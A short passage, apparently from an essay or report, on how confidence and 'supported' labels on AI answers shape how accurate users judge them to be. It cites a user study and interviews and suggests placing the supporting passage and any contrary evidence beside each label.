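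People rated correct answers 3.78 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who saw a confidence indicator rated high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, so the confidence level shown made as much difference as whether the answer was right. The indicator showed no sign of working differently on wrong answers. Differences between the types of indicator were small, and their effect on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

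Participants saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't open any sources, and the labels applied to whole answers. The result may therefore exaggerate a label's effect in a ledger where the evidence is one click away, though some people may not click. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that one took "very confident" to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A reader could easily take "supported" the same way. Showing the passage and any contrary evidence next to the label, along with who or what assigned the label, would make that mistake harder.
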